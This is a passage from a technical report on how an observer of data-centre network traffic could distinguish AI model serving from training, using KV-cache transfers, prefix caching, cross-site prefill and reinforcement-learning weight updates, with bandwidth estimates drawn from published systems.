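An observer could not tell these three workloads apart from average bandwidth alone. Decode differs clearly in message size, with messages hundreds of times smaller than in training, and in the number of GPUs that exchange data directly. An observer would need complete flow records to see these differences, because packet sampling would miss nearly all 25 kB messages.

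Prefill is much harder to distinguish from training. The slower backward pass could reveal a training run that uses only tensor parallelism. But DeepSeek's training schedule runs the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another, so the exchanges of the two passes are mixed together. The schedule also overlaps almost all communication with computation, as serving does with its two half-batches.

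How evenly traffic is spread across experts gives some indication of whether a model is being trained or served. During most of the training run, DeepSeek adjusted the routing after every step, making overloaded experts less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely. Serving doesn't correct the routing this way, so its traffic should be less even and should shift with users' requests. Extra copies of popular experts reduce this difference.

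Gradient synchronisation is the more dependable sign of training. One complete set of experts occupied 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, so the training cluster held at least two copies of every expert, and these copies had to receive the same updates. Each training step processed about 63 million tokens in about 20 seconds, during which a GPU sent up to 306 GB of all-to-all traffic.

The number of weights on each GPU gives an estimate of the gradient traffic. The routed experts contain about 654 billion weights, or 0.64 billion for each of the 1,024 GPUs. The other 17 billion are divided only by pipeline stage, which adds 1.07 billion per GPU. DeepSeek's schedule keeps two copies of the model's weights, so each GPU holds about 3.4 billion. At four bytes per gradient, each GPU would send at most 27 GB in a ring all-reduce, less than a tenth of the all-to-all traffic. At the full speed of the port, this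 would take about half a second out of every 20 seconds.

In serving, expert traffic stays within each group of GPUs. DeepSeek's average decode load would fill about seven groups of 144 GPUs, and these groups do not exchange tokens or gradients. The prefill groups do send KV caches to the decode groups, but only in one direction and in response to individual requests. An observer should therefore record flows for at least several training steps, which here take a few minutes, and look for large exchanges that connect the groups at regular intervals.

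A training run that fits inside a single expert group has no other groups to connect to. It must still synchronise gradients, because every GPU in the group has its own copy of the attention weights. But that exchange is between GPUs that already send each other tokens, so the observer would have to recognise it by its timing and size.

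## Sending the key-value cache from prefill to decode servers

When an operator runs prefill and decode on separate servers, each request's KV cache has to move from the prefill servers to the decode servers before decode can begin. These transfers are large, travel in one direction and usually cross the back-end network. Ordinary training on existing text has no close equivalent.

### Why operators separate the phases

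Chunked prefill shortens the delay that a long prompt causes for other users, but doesn't remove it. *Splitwise* (2023) proposed running prefill and decode on different machines, because their hardware needs differ.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, made a similar proposal and measured how much throughput is lost when both phases share a GPU. They served a model with 13 billion weights on one A100, using 512-token prompts and 64-token answers, and set limits on the time to first token and the time per output token. The GPU could handle 1.6 requests per second within both limits when it ran both phases. It could handle 5.6 when it ran only prefill and 10 when it ran only decode. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU running both phases.

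*ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists vLLM and SGLang among the programs that now support disaggregation, and Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot among the services that use it.

### One transfer, step by step

The router first picks the servers. Cardace's *Distributed Inference with llm-d and Kubernetes* describes this step in llm-d, an open-source system that runs vLLM across many machines. For each request, the router decides whether to separate prefill from decode. If so, it selects one prefill worker and one decode worker.

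The decode server needs free memory for the cache. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) models systems in which a request reserves this memory while waiting for prefill or undergoing it, which leaves less room for answers already in progress.

The prefill server then processes the prompt, and the cache moves to the decode server in one of two ways. Moonshot AI's Mooncake sends each layer's keys and values during prefill, which overlaps much of the transfer with the computation. With vLLM's main transfer software, the decode server fetches the whole cache after prefill has finished. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) points out that this adds the full transfer time to the time to first token. Zhong and colleagues still chose fetching, because a burst of finished prefills could otherwise overfill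 the decode servers. The caches wait in the prefill servers' memory until a decode server has room.

An observer who reads RDMA headers should expect to see the cache sent in two ways. A prefill server can push the cache by writing it into the decode server's memory, or a decode server can fetch it by sending small read requests and receiving the data in the responses. Most of the data travels from prefill to decode in both cases, even though the decode server starts the exchange when it fetches the cache.

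According to *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d*, by Kannan, Schour and colleagues, the transfer software notifies the prefill server when a transfer ends, and the prefill server frees its copy of the cache. The decode server adds the request to its batch and runs the first decode step. If the decode server crashes, the prefill server frees the memory after a time limit.

### How large a cache is

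An attention block runs several calculations, called heads, side by side. For each token, a KV head stores one key and one value, and each of these is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. A token's share of the cache is therefore:

cache per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Lin and colleagues apply this to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token needs 516,096 bytes, or 504 KB in binary units (1 KB = 1,024 bytes). A 100,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 48 GB in the same units, which takes about a second to send over a 400 Gb/s link at full rate.

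Older models can have larger caches despite having fewer weights. Zhong and colleagues calculated that a 512-token request to OPT-66B produces a 1.13 GB cache, more than four times as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B. OPT stores a separate key and value for every attention head, while in Llama several heads share each key and value.

Ten of these OPT requests per second would need about 90 Gb/s. Zhong and colleagues had only 25 Gb/s between servers, so they placed matching layers of the prefill and decode replicas in the same server and sent the caches over NVLink. An observer on the back-end network would have recorded no cache transfers. This arrangement does not work if the workers run in separate Kubernetes pods, a common way to isolate programs on shared machines, because they cannot use NVLink to reach each other even inside one server, according to NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference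 Communication Guide*.

Some newer models store a compressed representation instead of full keys and values, so the formula doesn't apply to them. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) reports that the cache for 100,000 tokens is about 9 GB in DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 1 GB in its successor, V4-Pro. At 400 Gb/s, these caches take about 0.18 and 0.02 seconds to send. For the same prompt, the transfer can be 48 times smaller on V4-Pro than on Llama 3.1 405B.

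### How fast prefill produces cache data

The average load on the network depends on how quickly prefill servers produce caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, defines KV throughput as the size of a request's cache divided by its prefill time. The researchers measured it for six models, each on one server with eight H200s.

For a whole cluster, the bandwidth that must leave the prefill servers is:

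cluster bandwidth = (number of GPUs ÷ GPUs per replica) × KV throughput

A cluster of 512 GPUs contains 64 of these eight-GPU replicas. The last column of the table is the result for 32,000-token prompts multiplied by 64.

| Model | 1,000 tokens (Gb/s) | 8,000 tokens (Gb/s) | 32,000 tokens (Gb/s) | 128,000 tokens (Gb/s) | 512 GPUs at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.9 | 32.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 3.8 Tb/s |
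| Qwen3-235B | 4.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 2.1 Tb/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 530 Gb/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 300 Gb/s |
| Kimi Linear | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 250 Gb/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 170 Gb/s |

MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B use full attention in every layer. The other four models use it in only one layer out of every four to eight. Their remaining layers keep either a fixed-size summary or the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. At 32,000 tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash therefore produces cache data at about a thirteenth the rate of MiniMax-M2.5.

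A longer prompt has a larger cache but doesn't always need more bandwidth. Doubling a very long prompt doubles the part of the cache that grows with the text but more than doubles the time full attention takes, because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B therefore need less bandwidth at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

Even 3.8 Tb/s is only 7.5 Gb/s per GPU when 512 GPUs share it, less than 2% of a 400 Gb/s port. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) likewise calculates that existing data-centre networks can carry DeepSeek-R1's caches without slowing the service. Cache transfers can also be much smaller than the traffic between experts. If DeepSeek-V3's cache is about as large as V3.2's, a prefill GPU that processes 4,030 tokens per second produces about 2.9 Gb/s of cache data, compared with up to 120 Gb/s of expert traffic. An observer who measures only total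 bandwidth would probably miss the cache transfers.

Coding agents can create a much heavier load. An agent often adds a short result to a long conversation, and a service that has kept the earlier cache only needs to prefill the new part. But if a different decode server takes over, the entire cache has to move. In the recorded coding sessions that Yoon and Yu examined, the median step had 66,700 tokens of context and only 1,100 new ones. For Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, the median transfer would need 28.6 GB/s (229 Gb/s) per GPU to finish in the time the prefill takes. That rate is about 30 times the figure for MiniMax-M2.5, but it applies only while a prefill is running. They also found that transfers typically took 1.10 times as long as prefill in records from one application on Alibaba's cloud.

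### What the transfers look like on the network

Most of the data moves between pairs of accelerators. With tensor parallelism, each prefill accelerator holds part of the cache and sends it to a decode accelerator that needs that part. *NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) gives the example of a 128,000-token request to Llama 3 70B, which has a cache of about 40 GB that four accelerators send as four parallel transfers of 10 GB each. The pairs change between requests because the router can choose a different decode server each time.

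A cache usually travels as multiple messages. vLLM stores it in many small blocks scattered through the accelerator's memory. Kannan and colleagues tested transfers of 1 to 8 GB, split into 1,000 or 10,000 blocks. The length in an RDMA header may therefore cover only one block, so an observer has to add up the blocks to find the size of the cache. The total can understate the length of the prompt, because the decode server skips any blocks it already holds.

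The blocks follow each other closely. On a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand link, two of the three transfer programs that Kannan and colleagues tested reached about 99% of the link's capacity. At that speed, an 8 GB cache takes about 160 milliseconds to send, and the port is almost full the whole time. Byte counts taken every 10 milliseconds would show a burst with a flat top.

Sending the cache layer by layer spreads the same data over the whole prefill. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 2,363-token prompt produces 80 pieces of about 9.7 MB, one per layer. The server sends them at nearly equal intervals if the whole prompt fits into one forward pass, so a recording of a single prefill could look as regular as training. But the next prompt has a different length, which changes the size and spacing of the pieces.

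Over longer periods, the timing of transfers depends on when requests arrive. *SARA* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that transfers from many prefill replicas form a Poisson process, in which each transfer starts at a random moment and the average rate equals the request rate. At ten transfers per second, the average gap would be 100 milliseconds, but about one gap in ten would be shorter than 10 milliseconds and one in seven longer than 200. Real transfers are probably even less regular, since requests to many services arrive in bursts.

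An observer who knows which model a cluster serves can also check the volume of cache traffic. Llama 3.1 70B stores 320 KB of cache per token, so at five bytes of text per token, each byte of prompt becomes about 65,000 bytes of cache. The observer should therefore be able to predict from the amount of incoming text how much data moves from prefill to decode servers, unless the service already holds part of the cache.

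### Collisions and the choice of decode server

Large data centres usually have several equally short paths between two racks. A common routing method hashes a connection's addresses and port numbers to choose one path for all of its packets. This works well for many small transfers, but two large caches can end up on the same path while other paths are idle.

Lin and colleagues simulated the problem for 16 GPUs serving Llama 3 8B, with four paths between the prefill and decode servers. The average cache was 1.6 GB. At 25 requests per second, up to 18 transfers shared a path while other paths were lightly used. In their proposed system, ARK, each server announces which path it is using so that other servers can avoid it. This reduced the average transfer time by 27.3% and the time to first token by up to 12.9%. At one request per second, transfers seldom overlapped, so ARK reduced the average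 transfer time by only 1.9%.

Simulations by Yoon and Yu also point to collisions as the main cause of delay. When the switches chose paths according to current traffic, a network with a third of the full capacity between racks met its response-time targets almost as often as one with full capacity. If each connection instead keeps to one of four paths, an observer who taps a single path misses about three quarters of the transfers between racks.

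Transfer time also depends on which decode server receives the cache. Ojewale's NetKV estimates the time for each server from its distance, the current congestion and the share of the cache it already holds. A distant server can be the better choice if it already holds more of the cache. In one example, a nearby server has half of a 10 GB cache, so the transfer takes two seconds, while a more distant server has 90% and needs only 0.4 seconds.

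In simulations of 64 GPUs with requests recorded at Moonshot AI, NetKV reduced the average time to first token by up to 17.6% compared with a scheduler that considered only stored caches and server load. Most of the gain came from a fixed map of which servers are close together. NetKV sent more caches to decode servers in the same part of the cluster, so an observer at the top of the network would record fewer of them. NVIDIA's *Topology-Aware KV Transfer* describes an experimental feature that can keep transfers within one rack or zone.

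In tests of llm-d on Google's cloud, Hua, Lee and colleagues, in *Topology as an End-to-End Contract*, cut the average time to first token from 2.15 to 1.157 seconds by matching each GPU with a suitable network card and checking that cache transfers actually used RDMA. Pairing prefill and decode workers that were close together cut it to 0.33 seconds. When they forced the transfers to use TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, 436 of 5,400 requests timed out. NVIDIA's guide reports about 98 seconds to the first token with TCP, versus 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep cache transfers on the RDMA network, where an observer can look for them.

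Optical switches could remove some of this evidence. Yoon and Yu propose giving each cache transfer its own light path through a switch that redirects light without reading packets. Such a switch could not export ordinary flow records, but its controller would still have to track which two GPUs each path connected and when. An inspector could ask for a log of those connections instead.

### The one-way transfer test

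Pipeline-parallel training also sends large amounts of data between pairs of accelerators, but its gradients return along the path the activations took. In cache transfers, only acknowledgements, read requests and completion notices travel back.

Cache transfers also vary in size with the prompt, while training repeats exchanges of a fixed size. Ojewale uses these differences in size and timing to explain why network schedulers designed for training don't suit serving, but doesn't test whether an observer could use the differences to tell if an unknown cluster is serving or training.

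Checking the direction of traffic one pair at a time can lead to mistaking training for serving, because a ring all-reduce also produces one-way traffic between neighbours. In a ring, however, the data eventually returns to where it started.

The one-way transfer test accounts for this. The observer draws an arrow from one machine to another if the first sends the second large amounts of data, then groups two machines together if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other machines. The members of a ring form one group, as do the stages of a training pipeline and servers that exchange tokens between experts. A prefill server and a decode server fall into different groups because no arrows lead back from decode to prefill.

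The machines in an ordinary training run must form a single group, since each copy of the model needs the gradients from all the others. Large one-way flows between groups are therefore evidence of serving, especially if their sizes vary with prompt length and their timing follows requests. Measuring traffic between groups separately also keeps the heavy traffic between experts within each group from hiding the much smaller cache transfers.

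One-way flows have other causes too. Storage servers send training data and receive checkpoints, so the observer should identify these servers and exclude their traffic. According to NVIDIA, NIXL, the library that llm-d uses to move caches, can also load model weights onto servers and send updated weights during reinforcement learning, which combines training with text generation. Weight transfers should have the same total size each time, whereas the size of a cache depends on the prompt.

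The test can also miss a return path if an operator sends gradients back over the storage network, or compresses them until they fall below the observer's threshold for a large flow. The observer needs records from every network that connects the machines, and should repeat the test with a lower threshold.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* notes that operators can switch identical machines between prefill and decode as demand changes. Over a full day, such a cluster could show flows in both directions and look like a single group, so the test works better on recordings of a few minutes. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) proposes running some prefills on decode servers with spare computing power. Those requests need no cache transfer, but the others still produce one-way flows.

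### When prefill and decode share servers

Many deployments have no cache transfers to detect. If a replica runs prefill and decode on the same accelerators, the cache stays where prefill created it.

Disaggregation doesn't always make serving faster. *Revisiting Disaggregated Large Language Model Serving for Performance and Energy Implications* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared running prefill and decode on separate GPUs with running both on shared GPUs, using two A100s, a small Llama model and 16,384-token prompts. Earlier comparisons had often given the shared arrangement only one GPU. With two GPUs each, the shared arrangement had the shortest time to first token at every batch size. Separation helped decode only in large batches. Above 32 requests, the shared GPUs ran out of memory for their caches and had to recalculate parts of them. Separation also used more energy at the clock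 speeds tested.

These results come from a single server without NVLink and don't show what is best for a large cluster. But they suggest that operators with small models, light demand or slow connections may have little reason to separate prefill and decode. Li and colleagues also passed caches through the server's main memory and its disk, and neither method would produce traffic on the back-end network.

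Without disaggregation, the back-end network carries only the traffic that replicas spanning several servers need. A pipeline still sends activations in one direction, so it passes the one-way transfer test. A replica that uses tensor or expert parallelism across servers forms a single group and fails the test, even though it is serving. If every replica fits inside one server, the back-end switches may carry almost nothing while the accelerators are busy, which is evidence against a training run that spans many servers.

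## Stored caches and transfers between data centres

When a user asks a follow-up question, the application usually sends the whole conversation again, although the service has already processed most of it. With prefix caching, the service keeps the KV cache from earlier requests and fetches it instead of recomputing it. Fetching these caches can put heavy traffic on the storage network. Smaller caches make it practical to run prefill and decode in different data centres and send the cache between them. An observer could mistake either kind of traffic for training.

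### Looking up a stored cache

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so two requests that begin with the same text have the same cache up to the point where they first differ. The service can't reuse anything after that point, even if later passages are identical. Ray and colleagues point out that a single changed token can cause a miss. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that trimming long contexts, which many companies do, can halve the hit rate.

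To find matches, the software divides text into blocks. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot AI's system, which uses blocks of 16 to 512 tokens. The software computes a label for each block from the block's own tokens and everything before them. For a new prompt, it looks up each block's label in an index, in order, until it reaches one that isn't there. The service can fetch the stored cache for everything before that block and has to run prefill on the rest.

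Suppose a request to Llama 3.1 70B has a 10,000-token prompt, and the service has already processed the first 8,000 tokens. The traffic depends on where it kept their cache:

| Location of the stored cache | Data fetched | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the accelerator that runs prefill | None | None |
| Main memory of the same server | 2.6 GB | Links inside the server |
| Main memory of another server | 2.6 GB | Back-end network |
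| Shared storage | 2.6 GB | Storage network |
| Nowhere (a miss) | None | None |

After a hit, the accelerators run prefill on 2,000 tokens instead of all 10,000 and produce 0.7 GB of new cache instead of 3.3 GB. A hit therefore adds a fetch but removes four fifths of the traffic that prefill would cause inside the replica. If decode runs on separate servers, one of them needs the full 3.3 GB either way.

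### Mooncake's shared pool

Mooncake pools spare main memory and solid-state drives in Moonshot AI's GPU servers. By early 2025 it ran on thousands of servers and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day for the Kimi chatbot.

For each request, a central scheduler estimates how long each prefill server would take to clear its queue, fetch stored cache blocks and run prefill, then picks the fastest. If that server lacks much of the stored cache, it copies the blocks from a server that has them. The prefill server then processes the new tokens, saves their keys and values in its main memory, and sends the cache to the decode server.

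Servers copy popular blocks across the cluster. When Qin and colleagues replayed recorded requests from Kimi, the 100 most popular blocks ended up on almost every prefill server. An observer would see large transfers in both directions between prefill servers, as well as the usual ones from prefill to decode servers. The software cuts each transfer into 16 KB slices and can spread them over all of a server's network cards, so the observer would have to add up traffic on several ports to find the size of one cache.

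A terabyte of server memory can hold the cache for about 3 million tokens of a model like Llama 3 70B. In most workloads that Qin and colleagues examined, a cache of this size achieved less than half of the best possible hit rate. A cache of 50 million tokens, which requires the memory of at least 20 servers, nearly reached the maximum. In a test with 10 prefill servers, sharing their memory raised the hit rate by up to 136% and reduced prefill computation by up to 48%.

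In another test, which replayed an hour of Kimi conversations on 16 servers with eight A800s each, Mooncake completed 59 to 498% more requests within the time limits than vLLM-based systems. The gain was largest under the strictest limit. This result also includes the benefit of separating prefill from decode, so the 10-server test is a better measure of what the shared pool adds.

### How soon requests reuse a cache

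Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, measured cache reuse on two Alibaba services, one for people using chat applications and one for programs calling an API. With unlimited storage, the hit rate would have been 62% for chat and 54% for the API. Earlier studies had reported more than 80% on artificial workloads.

In chat, 80% of reuse came within 10 minutes, roughly the time a person takes to read an answer and reply. For the API, 80% came within 10 seconds, because programs send the same instructions at the start of successive requests. Some blocks stayed in use much longer, up to 800 minutes in chat and 1,200 for the API. An observer should therefore expect mostly short intervals, with a few lasting hours.

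Many of these hits would cause no network traffic because the server could keep the caches in its own memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that, to serve the chat workload at the ideal hit rate, Llama 3 70B would need about four times as much cache space as the accelerators have available. The server's main memory can typically provide that. The API workload's caches would fit in the accelerators' own memory. Moonshot AI probably needed a larger pool because its prompts were longer. They averaged 12,000 tokens in the recorded conversations, while Alibaba's chat requests, including the answers, averaged about 1,000 tokens for a first question and 6,000 for a follow-up.

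Agents need far more storage. vLLM (2026) describes AgentX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from real coding sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. More than 96% of the input could come from a cache. *SGLang HiCache* (Xie, 2025) quotes the cloud provider Novita AI as saying that the cache hit rate of a coding service rose from 40% to 80% after it added shared storage.

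### Reading caches from disk

DeepSeek (2024) keeps caches on disk in units of 64 tokens and typically deletes unused ones after a few hours to days. According to Analytics Vidhya, 342 billion of the company's 608 billion input tokens (56.3%) came from this cache on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures.

The traffic this caused follows from the size of the cache. If each token took up 90 kB, as in DeepSeek-V3.2:

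- 342 billion tokens × 90 kB ≈ 31 petabytes in the day
- 31 petabytes ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 360 GB/s, or about 2.9 Tb/s

That is about 900 times the estimate for the answers DeepSeek streamed to its users. A more compact number format could halve it. The average across the 95 or so servers that prefill would have needed is just under 4 GB/s per server. DeepSeek reports peaks of more than 40 GB/s per server for cache lookups in its 3FS storage system.

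The service also writes new caches. If DeepSeek had stored every token that missed the cache and every token it generated, it would have written about 450 GB/s, more than it read. With agents, a service reads much more than it writes. In *DualPath*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on coding tasks for an average of 157 turns. The average turn had 32,700 tokens of context, of which only 429 were new, and generated another 176. A service that stored every new and generated token would read about 53 cached tokens for every token it wrote.

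At such high hit rates, the prefill servers' storage connections become the bottleneck. In the clusters that Wu and colleagues used, each server had eight network cards for traffic between accelerators but only one for storage. The prefill servers' storage cards were saturated, while the decode servers' were mostly idle. DualPath therefore also lets decode servers read caches and forward them to the prefill servers over the back-end network. This raised throughput by up to 1.87 times in batch work.

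DualPath can make a serving cluster fail the one-way transfer test. Stored caches travel from decode to prefill, and the cache for new tokens travels back, so the two kinds of server form a single group. Mooncake's exchanges between prefill servers don't have this effect, because they stay within the prefill group. If an observer finds only one group, the sizes and timing of the transfers can still help tell serving from training. But cache reads alone don't rule out training, since Wu and colleagues took their recordings from reinforcement learning, which is a form of training.

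### When fetching is worthwhile

Fetching a cache saves time only if the network can deliver it faster than the accelerators can recompute it. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for 8,192 tokens is about 2.7 GB. Eight A800s running at full speed would need about 0.46 seconds to recompute it, so the network has to deliver at least 2.7 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 6 GB/s. For eight H800s, which recompute the cache faster, Qin and colleagues put the minimum at 19 GB/s.

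Real transfers need more bandwidth than this because they don't overlap perfectly with computation. When Qin and colleagues limited network bandwidth in their A800 tests, the average time to first token stayed below two seconds as long as bandwidth exceeded 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s). At lower bandwidths, the network became congested and the delay rose sharply.

Operators with slower networks can compress their caches. In *ShadowServe*, Xiang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) note that Amazon's cloud can limit a GPU server's access to network storage to 19 Gb/s. Their system decompresses caches on the network card, which keeps the GPU free for the model. At 20 Gb/s or less, it achieved up to 1.35 times the throughput of decompressing on the GPU.

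Ray and colleagues compare costs instead of speed. They propose an "Internet for the KV Cache" that would store caches and move them between cloud providers, but they have not built it. In their formula, storing a cache is cheaper than recomputing it if:

(storage price per GB-hour × hours stored + transfer price per GB) × cache size in GB < GPU price per hour × hours of prefill

For example, a 100,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a 1 GB cache. Sending the cache over a 10 Gb/s internet link takes 0.8 seconds and costs about $0.09 at Amazon's standard rate, excluding storage. Recomputing it on eight B200 GPUs takes about 15 seconds and costs $0.47.

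In a separate comparison using Amazon's prices, storing the cache is cheaper than recomputing it if the service needs it again after a day, but recomputing is cheaper after a month. From these figures, the break-even point works out to about 26 days. This estimate is rough because the comparison assumes that the GPUs run at peak speed and appears to leave out the transfer price. Even so, operators seem to have little financial reason to delete caches within hours.

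### Prefill in another data centre

*Prefill-as-a-Service* applies the same reasoning to new caches. An operator may have fast chips for prefill in one data centre and cheaper chips for decode in another. The paper's case study has 32 H200s at a prefill site and 64 H20s at a second site that can handle both phases. An Ethernet connection of about 100 Gb/s joins the two sites. The model, an internal one with a trillion weights, has a small cache because it uses full attention in only one layer out of four.

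The scheduler sends a request to the prefill site only if its prompt has more than 19,400 uncached tokens. Shorter prompts stay at the second site because they benefit less from the faster chips and produce more cache data per second of prefill. About half of the requests exceed the threshold, and these average 44,000 uncached tokens.

The prefill site would complete 1.61 of these requests per second. Each has a cache of roughly 1 GB, so the connection would carry an average of about 13 Gb/s. The researchers calculated this traffic figure and the throughput from their measurements of the model's prefill times and cache sizes. They did not record the traffic on the connection.

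The two sites together could serve 3.24 requests per second, 54% more than a single cluster of 96 H20s. Part of this gain comes from more expensive chips, and at equal cost the gain falls to about 15%. Sending every prefill to the H200s, without a threshold, would let the two sites serve 2.45 requests per second.

The design depends on a small cache. With full attention in every layer, as in MiniMax-M2.5, the four replicas that fit on the prefill site's 32 GPUs would need about 240 Gb/s for 32,000-token prompts, more than twice what the connection can carry.

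A prefill site sends out far more data than an ordinary serving cluster. In the case study, the site sends about 400 megabits per second per GPU, more than 200 times the estimate for DeepSeek's streamed answers. It also receives very little data. At five bytes per token, a 44,000-token prompt is about 220 kB of text, so the site sends several thousand bytes for each byte it receives.

### How training's transfers differ

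The training run in the earlier example needs only 0.12 Gb/s of text, while DeepSeek's cache reads would have averaged more than 20,000 times that rate. Training on video needs more data than training on text, but heavy reading from storage is now at least as consistent with serving as with training.

Checkpoints are larger, and Wu and colleagues mention sizes of several terabytes. If a training run saved 5 terabytes every half hour, it would write an average of 22 Gb/s, still less than a hundredth of the estimate for DeepSeek's cache reads. Checkpoints and caches can even use the same equipment, as they do in DeepSeek's 3FS. An observer therefore has to look at how the transfers behave:

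| Traffic | When it occurs | Amount | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored caches | After requests arrive | Varies with the length of the shared text | Both, with more reads for agents |
| Training data | Throughout the run | Small and steady for text | From storage |
| Checkpoints | At intervals the operator sets | Nearly the same each time | To storage, from many servers |
| Prefill at another site | After long prompts arrive | Varies with the prompt | To the decode site |
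| Training across two sites | At each shared update | Nearly the same each time | Both, in equal amounts |

The observer can adapt the coupling test to storage by comparing incoming requests with storage reads instead of back-end traffic. The observer should allow for a longer delay, because some systems start fetching a cache only when the request reaches the front of the queue. Storage logs, if available, would also help, because a service reads popular blocks repeatedly within minutes, while a training run normally reads each part of its dataset once before starting over.

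The size of individual messages is less useful for identifying cache transfers. Serving software often keeps caches in pages of 16 to 64 KB, but Liu and colleagues cite tests in which 64 KB messages reached only 4 GB/s on a network that carried 16 MB messages at 49 GB/s. Their software therefore combines pages into larger pieces before sending them. Many small reads suggest a cache, but a cache transfer can also consist of large reads.

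Training and serving can produce similar average bandwidth between sites. Suppose an operator trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at two sites. At four bytes per weight, each gradient exchange sends about 2.7 terabytes in each direction, so exchanging gradients after every 20-second step would take about 1.1 Tb/s. If the sites instead trained separately for 100 steps before exchanging their accumulated weight changes, the average would be about 11 Gb/s, close to the 13 Gb/s in the prefill case study.

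The training exchange would be equally large in both directions and repeat about every half hour, while cache transfers would go mainly to the decode site and vary in size. These differences may not be obvious from the total traffic on the link, because *Prefill-as-a-Service* smooths its transfers to avoid congestion, and a training run could spread each exchange over the whole half hour. The observer would need to measure each direction separately and compare the traffic with when long prompts arrive.

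## Workloads that look like both serving and training

So far, serving has meant answering outside users and training has meant learning from existing text, but some common workloads fit neither description. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that a serving system generates, and large batch jobs can run a model for days without any users. Even an ordinary public service sometimes sends terabytes of weights across its network, or switches servers to a training run at night.

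### One cycle of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. It attempts a set of problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call these attempts rollouts. Operators often divide the work between two groups of accelerators. Generators produce the rollouts, and trainers use them to update the weights.

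At the start of a cycle, all the generators hold the same weights. A controller inside the data centre sends them problems, and they run prefill and decode with ordinary serving software. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses vLLM for this, and LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with SGLang. Each replica therefore has the same internal traffic as one in a public service, including the all-reduces of tensor parallelism and the all-to-alls between experts.

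The trainers then collect the rollouts and their scores. This takes little bandwidth, since 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each contain about 50 MB of text. The trainers run forward and backward passes on this text, synchronise their gradients and update the weights, as in any other training run. Finally, they send the new weights to the generators, and the next cycle begins.

An observer who records only the generators could mistake them for a serving fleet, because they never exchange gradients. Their shrinking batches may distinguish them. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generators finish a whole set of rollouts before the weights change. The batch tests by Singhania and colleagues followed the same pattern. Finished rollouts are not replaced, so the batch shrinks. For Llama 3.1 70B, each all-reduce in decode would fall from about 4 MB with 256 rollouts in progress to 16 KB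 with one, then grow again at the start of the next cycle. On a busy public service, new requests replace finished ones, so this decline should not recur on every replica at once.

### How much data a weight update moves

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about one trillion weights. In April 2026, LMSYS reported that a new method had cut the time to update them from 53.3 to 7.2 seconds. The test used 256 H100s as trainers and another 256 as generators.

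With the old method, one GPU from each of the trainers' eight pipeline stages broadcast its part of the model, so every generating GPU received the whole model and discarded most of it. With the new method, all the trainers send weights, and each generating GPU receives only the weights it needs. Mooncake's transfer software moves the data over RDMA.

The weights were in an 8-bit format, so the new method moves:

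- one copy of the model: 1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 TB
- number of copies: 256 GPUs ÷ 32 GPUs per replica = 8
- total: 8 TB in 7.2 seconds, or about 1.1 TB/s

Hao and colleagues measured almost the same total for Kimi K2 with a similar method. Their 256 trainers sent 7.9 TB to 128 generating GPUs in 7.53 seconds. They used 16-bit weights, which doubles the size of each copy, but had only four replicas to update.

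| Method | Precision | Received by each generating GPU | Time | Average rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to 256 GPUs | 8-bit | 1 TB | 53.3 s | 150 Gb/s |
| Direct transfers to 256 GPUs | 8-bit | 31 GB | 7.2 s | 35 Gb/s |
| Direct transfers to 128 GPUs | 16-bit | 62 GB | 7.5 s | 66 Gb/s |

GPUs in the same server can pass broadcast data to each other over NVLink, so a network port may carry less than the first row suggests. The rates for direct transfers are averages that include some preparation and loading time, so short bursts can be much faster.

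Over a cycle, the updates are a small part of the traffic. If a cycle takes five minutes, 31 GB per GPU averages 0.8 Gb/s, or 0.2% of a 400 Gb/s port. Like KV cache transfers, the updates are easy to miss in a measurement of total bandwidth.

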